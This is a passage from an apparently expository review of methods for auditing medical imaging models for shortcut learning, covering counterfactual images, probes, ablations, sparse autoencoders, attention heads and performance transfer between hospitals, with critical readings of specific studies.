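Many newer methods use diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in small steps, and use the classifier to steer these steps towards the desired prediction. In a 2025 user study of retinal scans, *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish such images from real ones. This realism reduces visible artefacts, but it also makes the generator's own additions harder to spot.

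Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods use one black box to explain another. Their alternative needs no generator:

1. For each image in a collection that the classifier calls diseased, find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce that classification when a mask covers the rest.
2. Take an image that the classifier calls healthy, and find the most similar diseased image.
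3. Within a small rectangle on the healthy image, move the pixel values step by step towards those found in the diseased image's minimal set.
4. If the prediction doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. With a tight limit on how much an image could change, the better version of the method flipped the prediction for 85% of the brain scans. With a different limit, it flipped 67% of the skin images. It did better at these limits than a diffusion model and a GAN (a generator trained against a discriminator, like DeGrave's). On the skin images, both flipped more predictions when larger changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion model's images showed a completely different lesion. The GAN's images resembled each other far more than the originals did, which suggests it had learned one standard change and applied it to every image.

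The comparison favours small edits, which the method was built to make. The method also loses much of what made the dermatology audit useful, because a patch of shifted pixels may have no clinical name. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need realistic images, since an auditor wants to find small changes that have no medical meaning but switch the model's output from "healthy" to "diseased". They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

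### Whole slides of tissue

Pathology slides are a harder case because one slide can contain billions of pixels and the relevant evidence may be spread across all of it. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz et al., 2026) presents a method for models that divide a slide into small tiles, convert each tile into a list of numbers, and give each tile an attention weight before combining them into one prediction.

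SCALE selects a tissue pattern before it alters the image. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numbers representing each tile into separate components, supplies candidate patterns learned from 141 million tiles. SCALE picks the one that best separates the target class from the current class, then shifts the numbers for the most heavily weighted tiles towards it. A diffusion model redraws the tiles to match, and the original slide model makes a new prediction from the edited slide.

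The team tried nine such changes on 134 slides from six types of cancer. These are some of the results:

| Change | Share of tiles edited | Average probability of the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, normal to tumour | 6% | close to 1.0 |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | 25% | about 0.9 |
| Prostate, growth pattern 4 to the more aggressive 5 | 1% | above 0.9 |
| Head and neck cancer, HPV-positive to HPV-negative | 50% | close to 1.0 |
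| Head and neck cancer, HPV-negative to HPV-positive | 100% | about 0.7 |

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes some of these cancers. A rapid response to a few tumour tiles is reasonable, since a slide with a small tumour is still a tumour slide. The weak response in the last row is harder to interpret, because the model may rely on more than the selected pattern, or the redrawn tissue may lack something that real HPV-positive tissue has.

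Qin and colleagues describe two results that should worry an auditor. If the prediction changes although the edited tissue shows no coherent change of diagnostic importance, the model may rely on something like stain intensity. If the tissue clearly changes and the prediction doesn't, the model may not be using evidence that pathologists consider decisive.

SCALE also reduces some of the generator's unwanted changes. When the team altered a single component instead of the whole pattern, the images often showed artefacts or unrelated changes. Redrawing each area separately left visible seams, which might affect a model's output. SCALE redraws overlapping areas in sequence so that each fits the tissue already edited, which cut the excess discontinuity at the borders by about 80%.

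Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image more plausible than those from the single-component and separate-area methods. In 58 of 60, they judged the edited image closer to the target class than the original was. These are modest tests, because the two comparison methods were simplified versions of SCALE, and the second test only required the edited image to look more like the target class than the original did.

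The pathologists also knew which change to look for, whereas the dermatologists in DeGrave's audit had to describe the differences themselves. The review therefore supports the claim that the images are realistic, but it was less suited to uncovering an unexpected shortcut. SCALE also can't edit individual glands or cells, and it depends on how the tile encoder represents tissue. If the encoder mixes two patterns, either could affect the prediction, but SCALE might be unable to change one without the other.

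## Signals inside the model: probes, learned concepts and attention heads

An auditor who has a model's parameters can also examine the values the model computes between the input and the prediction. An image network typically turns an X-ray into a list of several hundred or more numbers, called an embedding, and its last layer turns the embedding into a prediction. If a portable-scanner marker changes the prediction, information about the marker must pass through the embedding, where an auditor can look for it. Finding it there shows that the embedding encodes the marker, but not that the marker affects the prediction, because the last layer may not use that information.

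### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding reveals a signal:

1. Run a set of images through the model, without changing its parameters, and save each embedding z.
2. Label each image with the signal, such as the hospital it came from.
3. On some of the patients, fit weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is high when the signal is present and low when it is absent. (To get w·z, multiply each number in the embedding by its weight and add up the results.)
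4. Measure the AUROC of this sum on the other patients.

Suppose the toy pneumonia model's embedding has two numbers, z₁ for the opacity and z₂ for the marker. A probe for the marker will put all its weight on z₂ and get a perfect score. Because the probe doesn't use the model's last layer, it will get the same score if someone replaces that layer, −3 + 2z₁ + 1.5z₂, with −3 + 2z₁, which ignores the marker.

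To test for reliance, the auditor has to change the embedding and watch the output. Let v be the direction in which the embedding moves when the marker appears, here (0, 1), and let u be the weights of the last layer. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proves that moving the embedding along v leaves the output of a linear last layer unchanged exactly when u·v = 0. Here u·v is 1.5 for the original last layer and 0 for the replacement, so only the original's output changes. If several layers follow the embedding, the auditor shifts the embedding along v and runs those layers to see whether the output changes.

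The probe's own weights can be a poor choice for v, because they are fitted to detect the signal as well as possible. The average embedding of images with the marker minus the average of images without it is often a better choice, provided the two groups are otherwise alike.

### Hospital of origin in tissue images

UNI is a general-purpose pathology model that turns a small patch of a tissue slide into an embedding, which developers use to build classifiers. In *Adversarial Hospital-Invariant Feature Learning for WSI Patch Classification*, Zhang and Luber (2025) tested whether a probe could identify a patch's hospital from its embedding. They used 4,029 patches of two types of breast cancer from four hospitals, all from White women aged 60 to 79 to keep the patients similar. Their probe, a small neural network that can find patterns a weighted sum would miss, identified the hospital with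 an AUROC of 0.948.

They then tried to remove this information with three small networks, leaving UNI itself unchanged. The first, called a projection, turns UNI's embedding into a new one. The second predicts the type of cancer from the new embedding, and the third predicts the hospital from it. Training improves both classifiers, but it adjusts the projection to help the cancer classifier and hinder the hospital classifier. It hinders the hospital classifier by reversing the sign of that classifier's gradient before passing it back to the projection.

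| Embedding | AUROC for hospital | AUROC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| UNI, unchanged | 0.948 | 0.982 |
| After colour distortion | 0.914 | 0.920 |
| After statistical alignment of the hospitals | 0.450 | 0.470 |
| After the adversarial projection | 0.579 | 0.961 |

The projection kept most of the information about disease, but the alignment destroyed it. Colour distortion had little effect, which suggests that the hospital's signature involves more than stain colour.

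The 0.579 doesn't prove that the hospital information is gone. Zhang and Luber don't report training a new probe on the finished projection, and a classifier can fail because the projection adapted to it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found that after their adversarial classifier had fallen to chance, a new classifier trained on the same text representations still recovered the writers' demographic attributes substantially better than chance. The disease result may also be inflated, because Zhang and Luber kept only patches that another pathology model had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

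*Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) also reports hospital information in the embeddings of UNI and two other pathology models. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), embeddings that predicted cancer type well also tended to predict the medical centre well, so the cancer predictions may rely on the centre. Neither a probe nor a projection can show whether they do. To find out, the auditor would have to take a trained disease classifier, shift its embeddings from one hospital's average towards another's for the same disease, and see whether the diagnoses change.

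### Ablation

In an ablation, the auditor disables part of the model:

1. Run the model on a set of images and record the predictions.
2. Choose a component, such as one number in the embedding, and replace its value with zero or with its average over many images.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the new predictions.
4. Repeat with other components as a control, and compare images that contain the suspect signal with images that don't.

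If disabling a component changes the predictions mainly for images with a marker, the model probably uses that component to process the marker or something that accompanies it. Editing the marker in the image can show which. If disabling the component has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may carry the same information.

*Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of such redundancy in PILLAR-0, a model that turns a chest CT scan into 1,152 numbers, or channels. For each of 18 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, the researchers used 600 scans to pick the ten channels that best separated scans with the finding from those without it. On 1,564 other scans, probes using ten channels had an average AUROC of 0.798, compared with 0.793 for probes using all 1,152.

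Setting a finding's ten channels to zero lowered the AUROC for that finding by only 0.006 on average. The effect was specific, since the AUROC for other findings fell by just 0.00003, and the team describes the channels as selectively necessary. But because the loss was so small, the other 1,142 channels must hold nearly all the same information. The ablation measured the effect on probes the researchers had fitted themselves, so it doesn't show what a classifier in clinical use would rely on.

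### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find signals that someone has thought to look for, because it needs labels for them, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. The autoencoder re-expresses the embedding as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any one image. The aim is for each feature to respond to one recognisable thing, which the embedding's original numbers rarely do because networks tend to mix several unrelated signals in each number.

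Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, use a simple version on a pathology model whose embedding z has 768 numbers:

1. The encoder computes 3,840 features, h = ReLU(Wₑ(z − b_d) + bₑ). ReLU sets negative values to zero.
2. The decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from the features, ẑ = W_d h + b_d.
3. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise ‖ẑ − z‖² + λ Σ|hᵢ|.

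The first term in the loss is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, which pushes most of them to zero. Other versions replace this penalty with a rule that keeps the K largest features and sets the rest to zero. *Glyph* (2026) does this with K = 40 for embeddings of images, radiology reports and laboratory results.

A small example shows how this can separate mixed signals. Suppose a network stores three signals in two numbers. An opacity moves the embedding by (1, 0), a chest drain by (−0.5, 0.87) and a marker by (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses these same three directions as its weights, and all its constants are zero. For an X-ray with only an opacity, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU correctly leaves 1, 0 and 0. With an opacity and a drain, the embedding is (0.5, 0.87) and the features are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both signals are detected, but at half strength.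 The method therefore works best when few of the stored signals occur together.

### What the features respond to

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a model built for medical images, and DINOv3, a model built for images in general. The autoencoders had up to 8,192 features in four nested sets. Each set had to reconstruct the embedding on its own during training, so that the smallest would capture broad distinctions and the larger ones would add finer detail.

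With only ten features, BiomedParse kept 87.8% of its full embedding's performance at recognising anatomy, and DINOv3 kept 82.4%. These percentages look high partly because they include performance that random guessing would achieve. The full BiomedParse embedding had an AUROC of 0.907, so the ten features scored about 0.80, while random guessing would score 0.5, or 55% of the full embedding's AUROC. Counting only performance above chance, the ten BiomedParse features kept about 73%, which is still a lot given that they replace 1,536 numbers.

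The team also tested a copy of BiomedParse with random parameters as a control. Autoencoders reconstructed its embeddings almost as well as the trained model's (R² up to 0.915, against 0.941), but the resulting features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the features are meaningful.

To name the features, Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 from each model that corresponded most consistently to particular organs. MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, wrote a description of each feature from five images that strongly activated it and facts such as the type of scan and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma was then asked to pick that description out of five. It succeeded for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected from guessing. The test was fairly easy because the wrong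 descriptions came from randomly chosen features and could describe a different part of the body. No clinician checked the names. The dataset excluded pathological cases, so the features represented things like anatomy and scan type, not disease.

A broader test had a much lower success rate. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. They tried to name nearly all of the 16,384 features in its sparse autoencoder, then asked a language model to predict from each name whether the feature would be active on new examples. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing gets about 0.5 here. Only 288 names (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5. The scores may be low partly because the language model that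 wrote the names saw only text, not the X-rays.

Bouzid and colleagues also amplified some well-named features inside MAIRA-2 to test whether its reports responded to them, which can't be determined from a feature's name. Unrelated parts of the reports changed more often than the targeted parts did. Amplifying a feature named for telephoned notifications added a collapsed lung and a second effusion to one report. Either such names are incomplete or the features still mix several signals.

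### From a learned feature to reliance

If an autoencoder has a feature that responds to chest drains, the model encodes drains. The next step is to remove the feature's contribution from the embedding, leave the classifier unchanged, and compare the predictions with and without it.

Witte and colleagues did something similar with prostate tissue. Using matched images from two scanning set-ups, A and B, they trained a linear probe on the 3,840 features to tell the set-ups apart. They set the features most typical of B to zero, then trained a new classifier on images from A to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. On four set-ups not used in training, the average AUROC was 0.609 with all the features, 0.610 without the top 256 and 0.622 without the top 3,500. With the original embedding, it was 0.614.

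These gains are small, and the largest is hard to attribute to removing scanner information. The ranking ran from the features most typical of B to those most typical of A, so the 340 that remained were the strongest indicators of A. The team also trained a new classifier after each masking, so the experiment shows what a classifier can do without those features, not whether the original one relied on them.

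Fel and colleagues deliberately built a shortcut into their 1,152 training X-rays, in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a chest drain and nobody else did. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings from RAD-DINO and tested it on all four combinations of disease and drain. Accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same kind of classifier trained on balanced data. Each group had only 25 patients, but the gap is what one would expect if the classifier relied on drains.

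The team then tested whether an autoencoder could expose the shortcut without any drain labels. They took the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to score how spurious each one was. It flagged features for drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text such as "portable" and the edges of the image. Fel and colleagues retrained the classifier with a penalty on how much these signals affected its output, and in several versions the worst-group accuracy matched or exceeded the 56.0%. Reducing reliance on the flagged signals repaired the errors that the drain had caused, which is much better evidence than a plausible name for a feature.

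### An attention head that responds to the corner

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, looked for a shortcut in a different kind of component, the attention head. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention heads to combine information from them. Each head gives every patch a weight, and patches with larger weights contribute more to the summary the model uses to make its prediction. The model they examined, ViT-Base/16, has 144 heads and divides an image into 196 patches, so a head that weighted all patches equally would give each a weight of about 0.005. Its developers had trained it on ordinary photographs, not X-rays.

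On the first chest X-ray they examined, one head, L8H10, gave a weight of 0.346 to a single patch containing printed text in the top-left corner. The highest weight from any other head was 0.124. They then ran the model on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and counted an image as affected if the head's average weight in the top-left corner was more than twice its average weight in the centre, where the lungs are. By this measure, 123 images (62%) were affected. The average ratio was 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the rest. But the head usually focused less sharply than it had on the first X-ray. In affected images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of its attention on average.

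The same head met this criterion in 79% of 200 X-rays from another collection, and two other transformers each had a similar head.

To test whether the text drew the head's attention, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first covered the corner with plain grey. Attention to both the lungs and the corner rose, which suggests that the head responds to contrast rather than to text as such. They then used inpainting, which fills an area with texture from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in affected images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. This is good evidence that the contents of the corner drive the head. But the researchers measured only attention, so the result doesn't show that the text affects a diagnosis.

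The pattern also persisted after Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all 12 layers on 200 X-rays. Of the 123 images affected beforehand, 121 (98.4%) were still affected. The total rose to 125, while the average ratio of corner to centre attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2. Muhumuza and Kalenzi suggest that fine-tuning may entrench the shortcut, but two extra images are weak support for that, especially since the ratio fell.

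For the ablations, they switched to two classifiers that other developers had already fine-tuned on X-rays:

| Component disabled | Predictions changed, affected images | Predictions changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10, classifier for five chest labels | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, pneumonia classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| L8H10 and two other heads, classifier for five chest labels | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

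Disabling the heads changed some predictions, but none of the differences between affected images and the others was statistically significant.

### Redundant storage or no reliance

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the classifier stores the text signal redundantly, so other components make up for the disabled heads. They call the circuit "completely invisible to output-level evaluation". Redundancy is possible, as the CT channels showed, but the simpler explanation is that these classifiers don't rely on the text. A head can attend to a corner without later layers using its output, and disabling that head would then also have no specific effect.

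The ablation of three heads doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Muhumuza and Kalenzi chose the two extra heads because each concentrated its attention on few patches, and did not show that either head attends to text. They also identified L8H10 in the model trained on photographs, without checking that it behaves the same way in the classifiers they ablated. Disabling L8H10 in the five-label classifier changed only ten of 200 predictions, so they could easily have missed a modest difference between the two groups.

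The deciding experiment is to edit the text and record the diagnosis. The auditor would inpaint the text in the classifier's own input, inpaint an equal area elsewhere as a control, and also add text to X-rays that have none. Combined with an ablation in the same classifier, the results would mean:

| Editing the text | Disabling the heads | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the diagnosis | Changes it mainly in images with text | The classifier relies on the text, at least partly through these heads |
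| Changes the diagnosis | No specific effect | The classifier relies on the text through other or redundant components |
| No effect | No specific effect | The classifier does not noticeably rely on the text |

The claim that output tests can't detect this shortcut is therefore premature, since Muhumuza and Kalenzi never ran the most obvious one.

They instead propose fine-tuning one model on X-rays with consistent text and another on the same number of X-rays with the text removed, which they consider the definitive experiment. This would show whether text in the training data shapes the head, but to establish whether the model relies on the text, they would also need to edit it and compare the diagnoses. If the text in the first training set predicted the disease, the classifier trained on it would probably use the text as a shortcut. They could confirm this by editing the text, then check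 whether disabling the heads fails to reveal it.

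## Transfer to a new hospital

Transferring a model doesn't change the function it computes, so if both hospitals have set up the software in the same way, only the patients and the meaning of the signals can differ. But many statistics that seem to describe the model also depend on the patients, so comparisons between hospitals are easy to misread.

### A shortcut that seems to shrink

The toy pneumonia model adds 1.5 to the log-odds when an X-ray has a portable-scanner marker. Suppose 30% of X-rays have the marker at the hospital that trained the model, and 90% have it at the new one. The marker's SHAP attribution is 1.5 × (x − b), where x is 1 if the X-ray has the marker and 0 otherwise, and b is the fraction of background X-rays with the marker.

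| Patients | Background | X-ray with marker | X-ray without | Mean absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | Original | 1.05 | −0.45 | 0.3 × 1.05 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| New hospital | New | 0.15 | −1.35 | 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 1.35 = 0.27 |
| New hospital | Original | 1.05 | −0.45 | 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.99 |

The marker's importance seems to fall by more than half with a local background but rises by more than half with the original one, even though the model's weight for the marker is 1.5 throughout.

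Both figures are correct. The 0.27 measures how much the marker separates the new hospital's patients from one another. It is low because nearly all of them have the marker. The 0.99 measures how far the marker moves their predictions from the original hospital's average. An auditor who wants to know how many predicted risks the shortcut inflates needs the 0.99.

Such comparisons need a fixed background, but even with one, the rise from 0.63 to 0.99 shows only that more patients have the marker. The auditor should therefore report each signal's frequency next to its attribution.

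### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, were among the first to test whether neural networks that read X-rays work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and its labels also counted cases where the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

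The team trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH together, then tested it on other patients:

| Test X-rays | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network's pooled score of 0.931 was high because it could raise its score by telling its own two hospitals apart. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, scored 0.861. Within either hospital alone, the network did no better than the 0.815 it scored in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 does not show that it read Indiana's X-rays less well.

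A network trained to identify the hospital system was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but cropping out the corners would not have hidden the hospital system. When the team divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

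Zech and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this by building five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five sets had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at these two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
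| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the network scored higher on X-rays from its training hospitals and lower on those from Indiana. Each figure in the last column is imprecise because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, but the scores there fall as the training set becomes less balanced in either direction.

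A model trained for a single hospital can have the same problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the inverted files only when they looked through the images by hand.

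### COVID-19 and the letter in the corner

Many early COVID-19 detectors came from nearly the worst possible training data, in which all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors to see what they had learned. (The journal version appeared in 2021, as the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported.)

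Their first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second was meant to be cleaner. Both its 1,596 positive and its 96,270 negative X-rays came from the region of Valencia in Spain, and the same research team had published them. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both:

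| Training data | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Paper figures and NIH | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Valencia | 0.992 | 0.76 |

The cleaner dataset hardly reduced the drop in performance, and simpler networks showed the same drop. It also remained when X-rays were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so it is unlikely to have come from patients whose infection didn't show on the image.

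Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, which differed in style between the positive and negative sources. This suggested that the networks were using the markers, and the team confirmed it by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they describe, the negative X-ray's log-odds rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. The positive X-ray's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so it stayed firmly positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. The swap shows that the networks relied on the markers for those images, but a single pair isn't enough to estimate the average effect.

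### Why a shortcut can pass external validation

External validation means testing a model on data from a hospital that did not contribute to its training. It exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. Suppose a model only detects the portable marker, and that at both hospitals 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of other patients have the marker. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, here (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. The model therefore scores 0.75 at both hospitals, and the validators will report that performance held up, even though the model uses no information from the lungs.

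DeGrave and colleagues found that something like this could explain part of the 0.70 their networks kept. In both datasets, patients' shoulders were higher in the positive images than in the negative ones, and moving the shoulders to the top of a negative X-ray raised its predicted risk. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in the other dataset as in the one they were trained on. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

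A shortcut can do harm even if it works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest drains. Most hospitals treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a network that detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung itself could pass validation in many of them. It would then miss collapsed lungs in an emergency department, where patients haven't been treated yet. This can happen within the same hospital, because the model is being used at an earlier point in the patient's care. A validation set that mixes treated and untreated patients can hide the problem.

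A model's accuracy can drop at a new hospital even if the model doesn't rely on a shortcut. The new hospital may define the outcome differently, for example by dating sepsis from the first antibiotic instead of the first abnormal blood test. It may store the same laboratory test under another code, so that the model receives an empty field. It may have more patients with a subtype of the disease that is hard to detect at any hospital. The developer may also have trained the model on information that wasn't available at the time of prediction. Some of these problems are fixable errors. Differences in how hospitals decide whom to test and when are harder to handle. Those decisions affect almost every value in a patient record, including values that also carry real clinical evidence, so removing everything that varies between hospitals would leave the model with very little to use.

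### An estimate from shuffled pixels

Developers often have no data from another hospital. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate the loss in advance. They train a second model on scrambled copies of the same data, in which they have put the pixels of each X-ray, the time points of each heart trace or the letters and words of each report into random order. No doctor could diagnose anything from these. If the second model still beats chance, it must be using something crude, such as the overall brightness of the image, which often depends on the scanner. The estimate is

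expected external AUROC = AUROC on normal data − AUROC on scrambled data + 0.5

The team tried this on 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. These are some of the results (the estimates differ slightly from the formula because of rounding):

| Data | Normal | Scrambled | Estimate | Actual, other site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, five findings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
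| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Discharge notes, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

On average, the ordinary test score was 0.20 too high and the estimate was 0.04 too low. The scrambled models also scored close to chance (0.52 on average) on scrambled data from other sites, which supports the idea that what they had learned was specific to their own site.

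The method assumes that anything left after scrambling is a shortcut and that anything scrambling destroys is sound evidence, but neither is quite true. Scrambling a heart trace keeps the size of the voltages, and high voltages are a real sign of an enlarged heart muscle, one of the two conditions in that test. This may be why the ECG estimate was so pessimistic. A chest drain or a text marker disappears when the pixels move, so the formula counts reliance on it as sound. The estimate is best used as a warning that a test score is probably too high, but it can't identify the signal responsible.

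### Fairness corrections that did not carry over

A developer who knows about a shortcut can try to train it away, but the fix may also work only at the original hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this for age, sex and race. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from one Boston hospital, using six training methods, several designed to stop a model from using these attributes. They measured the fairness gap, the difference between two groups in how often the model misses disease. With ordinary training, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. The corrective methods nearly closed some gaps at the Boston hospital with little loss of accuracy.

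The team then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston weren't always fairer elsewhere. For detecting fluid around the lungs, the gaps between age groups in Boston and elsewhere were almost perfectly correlated (0.98). For detecting collapsed lungs, the correlation for gaps by sex and race combined was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, and weakly positive in three more.

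At Stanford, where it was trained, one model reported ill men and ill women as healthy at about the same rate. On the Boston X-rays, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women. The model could have similar error rates at Stanford while treating men's and women's X-rays differently, because two faults can cancel out by chance. A new mix of patients or scanners can upset that balance.

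Choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston was therefore a poor strategy. Choosing the one whose embeddings encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps at the other sites, on average across 42 comparisons. This makes sense, because a model can't rely on information it lacks, but one that merely balances its errors still has that information and may go wrong later. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes models trained to remove group information as only slightly fairer on new patients than those trained to do well on their worst group. It also quotes Zhang advising hospitals to test any outside model on their own data.

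### Heat maps at three hospitals

Many products show a saliency map next to each prediction, so that a doctor can spot when a model is relying on the wrong part of an image. If that worked, the maps would be especially useful after a transfer, when nobody yet knows which predictions to distrust. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this idea in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays, then tested both on 21,834 other X-rays from NIH, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to 12 findings per X-ray, this gave 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per model.

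The convolutional network still ranked patients well at the new hospitals. Its average AUROC over the findings the hospitals had in common fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, where panels of radiologists had supplied cleaner labels.

The decision thresholds did not transfer. With a threshold tuned at NIH, the convolutional network detected 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford (one of 121 patients). Its AUROC for edema at Stanford was still 0.83, but nearly all the patients with edema scored below the threshold. The transformer detected no edema cases at Stanford. A hospital can fix this by setting a new threshold on local patients, which does not change the evidence the model uses.

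#### The enrichment score

To compare thousands of maps, the team reduced each one to a single number:

enrichment = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and receives 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tighter frame would otherwise raise the enrichment by itself.

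For the convolutional network, the median enrichment of a reported finding seemed not to change between hospitals. The differences were −0.010 at Stanford and −0.011 in Hanoi, both well within the range expected by chance. But at Stanford the maps were less concentrated on the chest for five of the six individual findings with enough data, including enlarged hearts (−0.230) and collapsed lungs (−0.193). In Hanoi this was true of four out of ten, and no finding changed in the opposite direction at either site.

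A different mix of findings can hide such changes in the overall average. Suppose one finding has an average enrichment of 1.8 and another 1.4, and the model reports them equally often, so the overall average is 1.6. At a new hospital both fall by 0.1, to 1.7 and 1.3, but the model now reports the first three times as often as the second, so the overall average is still 1.6. An auditor therefore has to compare attributions between hospitals separately for each finding.

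The direction of the change also depended on the model. The transformer's pooled enrichment rose by 0.203 at Stanford. A shift in the maps shows that something about the data is different, which could be useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show whether the predictions have become less reliable.

#### Wrong findings with plausible maps

Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were false alarms, so there were plenty of errors to detect. The team measured how well a score separated correct reports from false ones, again as an AUROC. They compared enrichment with a simple measure of confidence, the distance between the model's output and its threshold. For the convolutional network:

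| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At two of the three sites, a sensible-looking map did not indicate that the finding was real. This is probably because confident false positives come from something in the chest that resembles the disease, so their maps are centred on the chest too.

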